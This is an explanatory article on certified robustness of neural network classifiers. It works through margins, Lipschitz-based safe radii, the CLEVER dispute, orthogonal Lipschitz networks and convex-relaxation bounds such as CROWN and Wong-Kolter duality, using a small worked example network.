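# Robustness certificates for neural networks: how they are issued, what they certify and how they are checked

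## What a robustness certificate says, and the number behind it

A robustness certificate is a guarantee that no change to a particular input, up to a given size called epsilon, can alter the decision that a classifier, usually a neural network, makes about it. To issue one, a program computes a number from the network and the input and checks whether the number passes a threshold. The subject dates from 2013, when researchers found that tiny, deliberate changes to a picture could make an accurate image classifier name the wrong object. *Certifying attack resistance of convolutional neural networks* (2019), by researchers at MIT and IBM, compares such a guarantee to the water-resistance rating on a watch, which covers the watch down to a stated depth but doesn't establish whether it will leak below that.

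### Scores, margins and adversarial examples

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of each pixel in a grey image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by fixed weights, adds constants, and applies a simple function to every result. This function is usually ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. A photograph that scores 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "truck" has a margin of 3.

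An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a hardly perceptible change could make a deep network misclassify an image. They found the change by searching for whatever most increased the network's error, and the same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different images. Battista Biggio and colleagues, working on security, had independently shown that an attacker could evade a trained classifier in this way. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that Biggio co-wrote, recounts this history.

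Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fooled GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, by changing each pixel value by 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Their explanation needs only arithmetic. If a score is a weighted sum of n inputs and the average weight has size m, shifting every input by epsilon in the direction that raises the score increases it by epsilon times m times n. For a 28-by-28 image (784 pixels) with weights of size 0.1, a shift of 0.05 per pixel adds 3.92 to the score. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and typically move the score by about 0.14. Testing a network with random noise therefore reveals little about what a deliberate change can do.

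Testing a network with known attacks does not prove that it is robust. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) cites two defences that looked effective until stronger attacks broke them. It instead proposes computing a "certificate of robustness" that holds against all attacks on a given network and input.

### How to measure a change

Any such guarantee must define "small" using a norm, which measures the size of a change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change. If one pixel goes up by 0.3 and another goes down by 0.4, the change has size 0.4 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2.

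The epsilon ball around an input x contains every input within distance epsilon of x, in the stated norm. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues draw it in *Robustness Margin* for a two-pixel image, where the l-infinity ball is a square centred on x with sides of length 2 epsilon. In l2 it is a disc of radius epsilon. The ball describes what an attacker may do, and Zhao (2026) warns in *From Approximation to Emergence* against reading it as a theory of what looks similar to people. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but can change many pixel values a great deal and so move the picture far outside a small ball.

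### The certificate as a statement about margins

Write class(x) for the class that the network predicts at x. A certificate at x with size epsilon is the proven statement that

for every x' with distance(x, x') ≤ epsilon, class(x') = class(x).

No program can establish this by trying the inputs one at a time. Even if each pixel in the 28-by-28 image can only keep its value or move one step up or down, there are 3 to the power 784 variants, a number with 375 digits.

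The statement can be reduced to one number, the smallest margin in the ball. The margin at a point x' is the score of the class predicted at x minus the highest score among the other classes. If the smallest margin is positive, the original class wins throughout the ball and the statement is true. Conversely, if the original class wins at every point, the margin is positive at every point. The smallest margin is then positive too, because the scores vary continuously and the ball includes its edge, so the margin reaches its minimum at some point in the ball. This equivalence depends on counting a tie as a failure, and *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) does so by requiring the winning score to be strictly higher than the others.

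A certificate's claim about a huge number of inputs reduces to whether one number, the worst-case margin over the ball, is positive. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Li, Xie and Li (2020) express this margin as a minimisation problem, solved once for each rival class.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a classifier with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes:

- class A always scores 1;
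- class B scores ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2).

At the input (0, 0), class B scores 0, so the network predicts A with a margin of 1. How far can the input move, in the l-infinity norm, before B's score matches A's?

Each ReLU returns either zero or its argument, whichever is larger, so B's score is always the largest of four quantities: 0, x1 + x2, x1 - x2, and their sum 2·x1. Inside the ball neither coordinate exceeds epsilon in size, and hence none of the four can exceed 2 epsilon. The point (epsilon, 0) attains that value. B's highest score in the ball is therefore exactly 2 epsilon, and the worst-case margin is

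1 - 2 epsilon.

The worst-case margin is 0.4 at epsilon = 0.3, so a certificate would be true, but it is -0.2 at epsilon = 0.6, so a certificate would be false. The margin reaches zero at epsilon = 0.5. At the point (0.5, 0), each ReLU returns 0.5, so B scores 1, the same as A, and any further step to the right changes the decision to B.

The critical epsilon is the true distance from an input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. Here it is 0.5. Strictly, 0.5 is the limit of such distances, since the two classes only tie at 0.5 itself. The critical epsilon is the same in the l2 norm for this network, because the l2 ball fits inside the l-infinity ball of the same epsilon and contains the same worst point, (epsilon, 0). *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, lists "adversarial radius" and "maximum perturbation bound"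 among other names for the critical epsilon, and treats the "minimum adversarial distortion" as the same quantity up to a negligible difference.

### The robustness indicator

Real networks have thousands of ReLUs or more, and computing their exact worst-case margin often takes too much computation. A program can instead compute a conservative substitute, which we call the robustness indicator. It has two forms, each with its own decision rule.

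The number behind a certificate can be a lower bound on the worst-case margin at a fixed epsilon. If the bound is above zero, the true worst-case margin must be too, and the program issues the certificate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) states the rule this way. If the bound is zero or less, the program issues nothing. Suppose a method can prove only that the margin of the small network above is at least -0.2 at epsilon 0.3. The true worst-case margin is 0.4, so the decision is safe, but this method cannot prove it. Methods differ mainly in how they bound the margin.

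The other form is a guaranteed safe radius, which consists of a distance r and a proof that no input within r of the original input gets a different class. The program then issues a certificate for any epsilon up to r. A method's certified radius at an input is the largest epsilon for which it can issue a certificate there.

Binary search can turn a margin bound into a radius. On the interval from 0 to 1, the search first tries to certify a radius of 0.5, then moves to 0.75 if the method succeeds or 0.25 if it fails, and continues to halve the step. Ten rounds narrow the interval to about a thousandth. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) describe the same procedure with an exact search at each step, which converges to the critical epsilon itself.

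Researchers use the word "certificate" for different things. Brau and colleagues use it for the radius, while Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, use it for a yes-or-no decision at a preset radius. The number should be kept separate from the statement, because a radius supports a certificate only if it has been proved safe. CLEVER, a robustness score from 2018, estimates a safe radius statistically. Weng and colleagues found the estimate close to the true minimum distortion on networks where they could compute both, but it certifies nothing, since nobody can rule out that the estimate for a particular input is too high.

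### Attacks bound the distance from above, certificates from below

An attack is a search for an adversarial example. The standard one, projected gradient descent, repeatedly moves the input a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error, and returns it to the ball whenever it leaves. If an attack succeeds at some distance, the critical epsilon is at most that distance. In the small network, an attack that reaches (0.7, 0.1), where B scores 1.4, proves that the critical epsilon is at most 0.7. It doesn't show that a radius of 0.6 is safe, and in fact that radius is unsafe.

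A certificate gives a lower bound on the critical epsilon. If a method certifies the origin at 0.25, the critical epsilon is at least 0.25. Combined with the upper bound of 0.7, this places the critical epsilon between 0.25 and 0.7.

A missing certificate is weak evidence of vulnerability, because it can mean either that an adversarial example exists in the ball or that the method was too loose to exclude one. A failed attack is also ambiguous, since the network may be robust at that input or the search may have missed an adversarial example.

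The gap between the two bounds can be wide. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) compares them on ten images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the certified radius was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the distance at which projected gradient descent succeeded. Ten images is a small sample, and the comparison alone doesn't show how much of the gap comes from loose certificates and how much from weak attacks. Weng and colleagues could separate the two on small networks, because they had the exact minimum distortion from a slower program. The certified radius there was 2 to 3 times smaller than that minimum, so much of the gap came from the certificates.

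### Sound and complete methods

A method is sound if it never certifies an input that has an adversarial example in the ball. Without soundness a certificate is worthless, but soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that refuses to certify any input is sound. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) calls such a certifier "vacuous".

A method is complete if, given enough time, it always either certifies the input or finds an adversarial example. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a stated property of a network or find a counterexample. Liu and colleagues let it return one of three answers: the property holds, it is violated, or unknown. A sound and complete verifier that always finishes never has to answer "unknown". Many methods give up completeness for speed. Some of these, which work by random sampling, also relax soundness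 by accepting a small, stated probability of a false certificate, such as 0.1 percent.

The scoring rules of the field's annual competition show how researchers weigh these properties. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a verifier earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earned nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer.

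### Unchanged does not mean correct

A certificate concerns only the stability of a decision, and its definition doesn't involve the true class. If the right answer at (0, 0) in the small network were B, a certificate at epsilon 0.4 would still be true, because the network would give the same wrong answer throughout the ball. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require knowing the right answer when the network runs, which would make the network unnecessary.

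Stability is still useful in operation, even though an attacker may already have altered the input the program receives. Suppose that input has a certificate at epsilon and the attacker moved it by no more than epsilon. Since distance is the same in both directions, the original input lies within the certified ball and gets the same class. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the standard practice on this basis, which is to use the prediction if it has a certificate and abstain otherwise.

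Because each certificate covers one input, researchers score a whole network by its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly, according to their known labels, and that a method certifies at a stated epsilon. In an invented example with 1,000 test inputs, the network classifies 900 correctly, a method certifies 600 of those, and an attack succeeds on 200 of the other 300. Certified accuracy is 60 percent. The true share of inputs that are both correctly classified and robust lies between 60 and 70 percent, because the remaining 100 correctly classified inputs have neither a certificate nor a known adversarial example. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls this undecided share, here 10 percent, the "certification gap". A tighter certification method or a stronger attack can shrink it.

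## Guaranteed distances from Lipschitz constants, from 2013

The oldest way to guarantee a safe radius is to use the Lipschitz constant, the most that a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If a class score has a Lipschitz constant of 3, moving the input by 0.1 in any direction changes the score by at most 0.3. Szegedy and colleagues bounded this constant for a deep network in the 2013 paper that described adversarial examples, to see how much the network could amplify a small change to its input.

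### Multiplying the layers

Their upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is the product of the constants of its layers. If the first layer can lengthen a change by a factor of at most 3 and the second by at most 2, the two together can lengthen it by a factor of at most 6. The bound depends only on the weights, because the fixed numbers that a layer adds are the same for both inputs and cancel in the difference, and ReLU never widens the gap between two numbers. In the l2 norm, the constant of a weight matrix is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it lengthens any vector.

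For AlexNet, an image classifier with eight layers of weights, Szegedy and colleagues found bounds between 2.75 and 11 for each layer. The bounds multiply to about 790,000, so even a margin of 10 would guarantee a distance of only about 0.00001.

The product of the layers' constants is usually far too large, because a change in the input would grow that much only if every layer stretched it as much as possible. The direction that one layer stretches most would have to come out pointing in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and so on to the end, with no ReLU cutting any of it to zero. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, noted that the constant can grow exponentially with depth. Twenty layers with a constant of 2 give a factor of about a million. The product is also larger than necessary when a layer's own constant is overestimated. Luo, McDermott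 and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, showed that the sigmoid, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU, has a constant of 1/4, where earlier work had used 1. The larger value still gives a valid bound, but makes it four times larger for every sigmoid layer.

In practice, the product can be very loose. For GoogLeNet, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports a bound of about 10 trillion, while the largest ratio of output change to input change among the sampled inputs was 0.05. That comparison exaggerates the problem, since samples can easily miss the steepest places. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018), Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama report that, for a small digit classifier, their own, tighter product was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. They also remark that the distances guaranteed by earlier certificates of this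 type were smaller than the step between neighbouring pixel values, even for small networks.

### From a slope to a radius

Let g_j(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival class j, and let L_j be a Lipschitz constant of g_j. Then for every other input x',

g_j(x') ≥ g_j(x) - L_j · distance(x, x').

The right-hand side stays positive as long as the distance is less than g_j(x) / L_j, the margin divided by its Lipschitz constant, so the prediction cannot change to class j within that distance. The smallest of these ratios over all rival classes is a guaranteed safe radius.

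Often the available constant belongs to the whole list of scores instead. Suppose that the list, taken as a vector, moves by at most L times the distance in l2. The margin can then shrink faster than L, because the winning score can fall while the rival's score rises. If each moves by 3, the score vector has moved by the square root of 18, about 4.24, but the margin has lost 6. The ratio is the square root of 2, and no other combination of changes does worse. The guaranteed radius is therefore

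margin / (√2 · L).

Brau and colleagues give the general rule, in which the factor depends on the norm and rises to 2 for l-infinity. Tsuzuku and colleagues also describe a way to avoid the loss from this factor, by bounding the Lipschitz constant of the network up to its last layer and multiplying that bound by the length of the difference between the two classes' final weight vectors.

The small network from the first section shows both a tight and a loose result. Its first layer computes x1 + x2 and x1 - x2, and its second adds the two ReLU outputs to give B's score. Class A's score never changes, so the margin changes exactly as fast as B's score. Each layer has an l2 norm of √2, so the product is 2. The margin at the origin is 1, which gives a guaranteed radius of 0.5, equal to the critical epsilon. The result is tight because a step to the right produces the largest possible change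 in both layers, raising both hidden values equally before the second layer adds them. Using the constant of the score vector, which is also 2, would have brought in the factor of √2 and cut the radius to 0.35.

In l-infinity, the norm of a weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. This norm is 2 for each layer, so the product is 4 and the radius is 0.25, half the true distance. The radius falls short because the bound is computed as if both hidden values could reach 2 epsilon at once. No input achieves this, since x1 + x2 reaches 2 epsilon only when x2 = epsilon, and x1 - x2 only when x2 = -epsilon.

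### Slopes near the input

A global constant has a further weakness, even when someone can compute it exactly. An ideal robust classifier would be almost flat within each class and steep only in the narrow zones between classes, and those zones alone would set its constant. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, therefore used only the slopes near the input. Choose a distance R, and let L_j(R) be the steepest slope of g_j anywhere within R of x. The decision cannot change within a distance of

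min( R, smallest over j of g_j(x) / L_j(R) ).

The cap at R is necessary because L_j(R) bounds the slope only within distance R of the input. A larger R raises the cap but may include points where the slope is steeper, so Hein and Andriushchenko looked for the best R by binary search. They measured slope by the size of the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the margin changes with each input coordinate. This size is the gradient's Euclidean length for l2 changes and the sum of its entries' absolute values for l-infinity changes.

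The local bound is no better than the global one at the origin of the small network, because the steepest region begins there. At the input (-1, 0), B also scores 0 and the margin is again 1, so the global constant still gives 0.5. But within a distance of 0.71 from this point, both ReLUs return zero and the margin is constant. Slightly further out, only one ReLU is active, and the slope is √2 instead of 2. The local bound therefore gives 0.71, while the true distance is 1.41.

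Hein and Andriushchenko's theorem requires a smooth function, which a ReLU network is not, though later work on CLEVER extended it to ReLU. For linear classifiers the theorem is exact. On networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, it gave radii between about 1.4 and 8 times larger on average than the product of layer norms, depending on the data and the training. The switch from global to local slopes probably accounts for only part of this gain. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' ordinary network, the steepest slope found anywhere was only 1.13 times the steepest found near the data points, so most of the slack in the product bound came from multiplying the layer norms.

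The hard part is proving an upper bound on the steepest slope in a ball. Hein and Andriushchenko proved one for networks with one hidden layer and for classifiers that compare the input with stored training examples. With more layers, their technique has to follow almost every path through the network separately. Their bounds were also loose in some cases. For one of the classifiers that use stored examples, the average guaranteed radius on handwritten digits was 0.045, while their attack needed an average change of 3.12. They called finding tight bounds for deep networks a major open problem.

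### CLEVER and the dispute over it

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, kept the local formula but replaced the proved bound on the slope with a statistical estimate. This made it possible to score large image classifiers, for which nobody had a useful bound. Their score, CLEVER, works as follows for one image and one rival class:

1. Draw 1,024 random points from a ball around the image and compute the size of the margin's gradient at each.
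2. Keep the largest value, and repeat the draw 500 times to obtain 500 maxima.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima, and take its upper end as the estimate of the steepest slope.
4. Divide the margin by this estimate, and cap the result at the radius of the ball.

The third step relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. If the maximum of many independent samples, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper endpoint, which suits a slope that cannot exceed some limit. The fitted endpoint can lie above every sampled value, which is meant to correct for steep places that the samples missed. A standard goodness-of-fit test rejected the distribution for almost none of the images.

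A good fit to the sampled maxima does not rule out a steeper slope where no sample was taken. In the small network, the steepest region fills a quarter of any ball around the origin, so a few dozen samples will almost certainly include a point in it. If a steep region filled only a millionth of the ball, all 512,000 samples would miss it about 60 percent of the time. Missing it is dangerous because underestimating the maximum slope makes the radius too large.

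Weng and colleagues' own results contain such errors. On Inception-v3, a large image classifier, for up to 25 percent of the images tested, the l2 score exceeded the size of an adversarial perturbation that an attack had found. On two other large networks, this happened for at most 4 percent. Weng and colleagues noted that the excess was fairly small, which is a fair defence of CLEVER as a way to compare networks but doesn't make its scores guarantees.

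Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He also constructed a case in which the estimate fails completely, by placing a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network to round each pixel to one of 255 levels. This barely changes the network's decisions and leaves it vulnerable. But a staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives the highest possible robustness score. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases like this, where the gradients become useless but the weakness remains.

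CLEVER's theory excludes functions that jump, so Goodfellow replaced each jump in the staircase with a steep ramp. The function then has a finite Lipschitz constant, as the theory requires, and narrowing the ramps can make the chance of sampling a non-zero gradient arbitrarily small. He added that rounding in computer arithmetic can turn a small gradient into exactly zero, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

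Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), arguing that the score is a tool for a network's designers, who know about any staircase and can allow for it. Since the staircase's output is close to its input, the researchers skipped it when computing gradients and used the gradient of the network behind it. They tested this on 100 ImageNet photographs with a 121-layer network. Masking no longer raised the score. With a randomly chosen rival class, the average was 0.36 without masking, 0.26 with coarser pixel values and 0.28 with JPEG compression.

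That answers the staircase example when the user knows what to remove, a case Goodfellow had already conceded. It doesn't address his main point, because the corrected score is still an estimate from samples. The same reply introduced a version that also estimates how quickly the slope changes. This version also depends on sampling, and it gave higher scores than the original in some tests and lower scores in others.

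### Networks with a known constant

Designers can also avoid having to estimate the Lipschitz constant by building a network whose constant is known before training starts. They usually give every layer a constant of 1, so that the product of the constants is 1 at any depth. Computing a certificate then takes one run of the network to get the margin and a single division to get the radius.

Setting the constant to 1 does not by itself increase the certified radius. If we halve both scores of the small network, its l2 constant falls from 2 to 1, but its margin also falls from 1 to 0.5, so the radius stays at 0.5. Training has to produce large margins while the constant stays fixed. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 on one photograph, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with constant 1 had a certified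 radius of 0.24 on the same photograph.

The layers must also avoid shrinking the signal. Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm gives it a constant of 1, but the matrix may still shorten some vectors. If each of ten layers halves a vector's length, it ends up about a thousand times shorter, and the margins shrink too. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they preserve the length of every vector, as a rotation does. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the product of the norms is exact for the weights. The first layer of the small network is √2 times an orthogonal matrix, which helps to explain why its l2 bound had no slack. ReLU still shortens a vector whenever it turns a negative number into zero, so many of these networks use other activation functions, such as one that sorts pairs of values.

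To keep weight matrices close to orthogonal during training, Cisse and colleagues added a penalty that grows as a matrix departs from orthogonality. This brings the Lipschitz constant close to 1 but doesn't guarantee that it equals 1. Later designs train an unrestricted matrix and use a formula to convert it into an orthogonal one. One formula subtracts the matrix's transpose from it and takes the matrix exponential of the difference. The exponential is always orthogonal. The conversion is exact in principle but adds computation to every training step.

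In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) start from orthogonal matrices and make each training step a small rotation. This keeps the weights orthogonal apart from small approximation errors, which they correct once per pass through the training data. They also had to replace convolutions, the layers that combine neighbouring pixels using the same small grid of weights across the whole image. They proved that a convolution of a single channel (one layer of the image, such as its red values), with the edges wrapped around, preserves all lengths only if its grid has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or -1, in which case it merely shifts the image. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, fell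 from 85.0 to 62.2 percent.

### Certified accuracy in 2026

The table gives LipNeXt's best results at epsilon = 36/255 for each test set, and also at epsilon = 1 for ImageNet. All figures are percentages, and epsilon is an l2 distance with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For the two CIFAR sets, the training data included artificially generated images. The two ImageNet rows come from separate networks, each trained for its own epsilon.

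| Test set | Ordinary accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 | – |
| ImageNet | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |
| ImageNet | 41.0 | – | – | 22.4 |

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen steadily. Among networks trained without generated images, a 2021 network with orthogonal layers reached 61.4 percent at epsilon = 36/255, BRONet (2025) reached 70.6 percent and LipNeXt reached 73.2 percent. On ImageNet at epsilon = 1, LipNeXt reached 22.4 percent, compared with 14.2 percent for an earlier Lipschitz network, but LipNeXt has two billion weights and the earlier network has 51 million. On ImageNet at epsilon = 36/255, LipNeXt reached 41.2 percent without generated images, only slightly more than the 40.7 percent BRONet reached with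 them.

Small differences of this kind may be due to chance. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten copies of a digit classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost identical ordinary accuracy, but the share of inputs that a verifier could certify had a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points at one epsilon. Le and Cao list the BRONet and LipNeXt papers among eleven that report gains without confidence intervals. Their networks had no Lipschitz constraint, and they chose values of epsilon around which certified accuracy falls steeply, so the spread for networks like LipNeXt could be much smaller, but it can't be determined from single published figures.

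*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) ranks Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing, which certifies by random sampling, as the strongest methods for l2. Lipschitz certificates have no risk of sampling error, but they assume exact arithmetic. Rounding errors have made some certifiers of this type unsound, so one group wrote a certifier with a machine-checked proof.

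The approach has not yet carried over to transformers, the design behind current language models. Their attention layers multiply one function of the input by another, so their slope has no upper limit. Researchers have built substitute layers with a finite Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The certified l2 distances also remain short when measured in l-infinity. An l2 radius of 36/255 covers a change to one colour value of 36 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the same radius covers only about 0.0025 per value, which is less than one step.

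## Convex bounds and a procedure for issuing certificates, from 2017

A Lipschitz constant summarises a network's behaviour, either everywhere or within a region, as a single slope. From 2017 researchers increasingly computed the other form of the robustness indicator, a lower bound on the worst-case margin at a fixed epsilon. They worked through the network layer by layer. For each neuron (one entry of a layer, computed as a weighted sum followed by a ReLU), they bounded the values it can take while the input stays in the ball. A tighter bound has to account for how the neurons' values depend on one another, which takes more computation.

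### Intervals

The simplest method computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. Each input coordinate starts in the interval from x - epsilon to x + epsilon. The lower bound of a weighted sum uses the low end of each interval whose weight is positive and the high end of each whose weight is negative. The upper bound uses the opposite ends. With weights 2 and -3 and inputs in [0, 1] and [1, 2], the sum lies between 2·0 - 3·2 = -6 and 2·1 - 3·1 = -1. A ReLU then replaces any negative end of the interval with zero. Li and colleagues count four matrix-vector products per layer, so the method takes computation of the same order as running the network.

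In the small network from the first section, both hidden sums, x1 + x2 and x1 - x2, lie between -2 epsilon and 2 epsilon around the origin. Each ReLU output is therefore at most 2 epsilon, class B scores at most 4 epsilon, and the margin is at least

1 - 4 epsilon.

This is positive up to epsilon = 0.25, half the true distance. The l-infinity Lipschitz product gave the same radius because neither calculation accounts for the fact that the two sums cannot both reach 2 epsilon at the same input.

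The error in interval bounds grows quickly with depth. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, tested them on a network with two inputs, four hidden layers of 100 neurons and random weights. At a small epsilon, the network's first output could vary only between 1.81 and 1.85, but the interval bounds were -11.68 and 13.47. Interval bounds are useful mainly for networks trained with them in mind.

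### The triangle around an uncertain ReLU

Suppose the value z entering a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU returns z unchanged, and if u is at most zero, it returns zero. In both cases the ReLU is linear between l and u and needs no approximation. The difficulty comes from uncertain ReLUs, for which l is negative and u is positive.

Between l and u, the graph of an uncertain ReLU is a line with a bend at zero. The smallest convex region that contains it is a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). (A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points.) Three inequalities describe the triangle, where a is the ReLU's output:

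- a ≥ 0;
- a ≥ z;
- a ≤ u / (u - l) · (z - l).

If every uncertain ReLU may return any value in its triangle, finding the smallest margin becomes a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints that standard software can solve in polynomial time. This enlarged problem, called a relaxation, allows every output the real network can produce and some it cannot, so its minimum is never above the true worst-case margin.

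For the small network, l = -2 epsilon and u = 2 epsilon, so the top edge of each triangle is z/2 + epsilon. Adding the two edges gives

B's score ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + (x1 - x2)/2 + 2 epsilon = x1 + 2 epsilon ≤ 3 epsilon.

The margin is at least 1 - 3 epsilon, which certifies the origin for epsilon up to 1/3. This bound is tighter than the interval bound because x2 cancels out, but it is still not exact. At the point (epsilon, 0), both hidden sums equal epsilon, so each ReLU returns epsilon, but its triangle allows values up to 1.5 epsilon.

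Solving such programs for a realistic network is slow, because the triangles need good values of l and u, and getting the tightest values means solving further linear programs for every neuron. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, by Hadi Salman and colleagues, estimates that ten images and a network of 10,000 neurons require about 100,000 programs. At ten seconds each, that takes more than eleven days on one processor.

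### Carrying lines back to the input

A faster method replaces each triangle with two straight lines, one above the ReLU and one below it. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin with some slope between 0 and 1, and replaces the triangle's two lower edges. A program can then bound the margin without solving any linear program:

1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's ReLU outputs.
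2. Replace each ReLU with its lower line if its weight in the sum is positive, and with its upper line if the weight is negative. Either choice can only lower the total.
3. Use the layer's own weights to rewrite the result as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs.
4. Repeat until only the input coordinates remain.
5. Take the value of this linear function at x and subtract epsilon times the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which is the most that an l-infinity change can take away.

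Fast-Lin, which Weng and colleagues published in 2018, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. Zhang, Weng and colleagues introduced CROWN in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018). CROWN chooses the lower slope for each neuron, using 1 if u is at least the absolute value of l and 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. For l = -1 and u = 3, the area is 0.5 with slope 1, 1.5 with Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75, and 4.5 with slope 0.

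On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, this change raised the average certified l-infinity radius by 26 percent, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, and increased computing time from 9 to 17 seconds per image. On a four-layer digit classifier, the radius grew by 21 percent. Zhang and colleagues averaged over 100 images and tested one randomly chosen rival class for each, so a radius against all rivals would be smaller. The networks had not been trained to be easy to certify, and even the improved CIFAR-10 radius is less than half of one step in pixel brightness, if pixel values span a range of 1.

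CROWN also handles activation functions without straight pieces, such as the sigmoid, by using tangents and chords as the two lines. Its running time grows with the square of the number of layers, because every hidden layer needs its own values of l and u, and computing each set requires another backward pass to the input. Zhang and colleagues could still process a network with more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. Many exact verifiers now compute bounds of this kind at each step of their search.

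### The dual objective J

Wong and Kolter had derived a similar calculation from the linear program itself. Every linear program that seeks a minimum has a companion problem, called its dual. Any permissible solution of the dual, even a poor one, gives a number no higher than that minimum. Software can therefore use a dual solution that is quick to compute instead of searching for the best one. The argument takes a few lines of algebra for a ReLU network.

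Number the layers from 1 to n. Let h_i be the list of values that enter the ReLUs of layer i and a_i the list that leaves them, so that

h_i = W_i a_(i-1) + b_i.

Here a_0 is the changed input x', and h_n is the list of scores. The list c has 1 for the predicted class, -1 for one rival and 0 for all others. The margin over that rival is c·h_n, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

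Now choose a list of numbers p_i for each layer, with p_n = c and the others free. The difference h_i - W_i a_(i-1) - b_i is zero for every real input, so subtracting p_i times this difference from the margin changes nothing. After collecting terms,

c·h_n = sum of p_i·b_i + q_0·x' + sum over hidden layers of (q_i·a_i - p_i·h_i),

where q_(i-1) is p_i multiplied by the transpose of W_i. This equation holds for every input and for every choice of the free numbers.

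The next step is to minimise each part separately. The result can be too low, since different parts may reach their minimum at different inputs, but it can never be too high. Over the l-infinity ball, q_0·x' is at least q_0·x - epsilon·|q_0|, where |q_0| is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The hidden-layer terms depend on the choice of p. Wong and Kolter set p = q where the ReLU is certainly on and p = 0 where it is certainly off, which makes both kinds of term vanish. For an uncertain ReLU they set p = u / (u - l) · q. If q is positive, the smallest value of the term in the triangle is then zero. If q is negative, the smallest value lies on the triangle's top edge and equals -|l|·|p|. The total is

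J = sum of p_i·b_i + q_0·x - epsilon·|q_0| - sum of |l|·|p|,

with the last sum taken over uncertain ReLUs whose p is negative. (Wong and Kolter write the same formula with the signs of p and q reversed.)

The first two terms give the value at x of a linear function used in place of the margin. The third is the most that a change of size epsilon can subtract from this function. The last is the further reduction due to the uncertain ReLUs, and it is zero if every ReLU is certain to be on or off throughout the ball.

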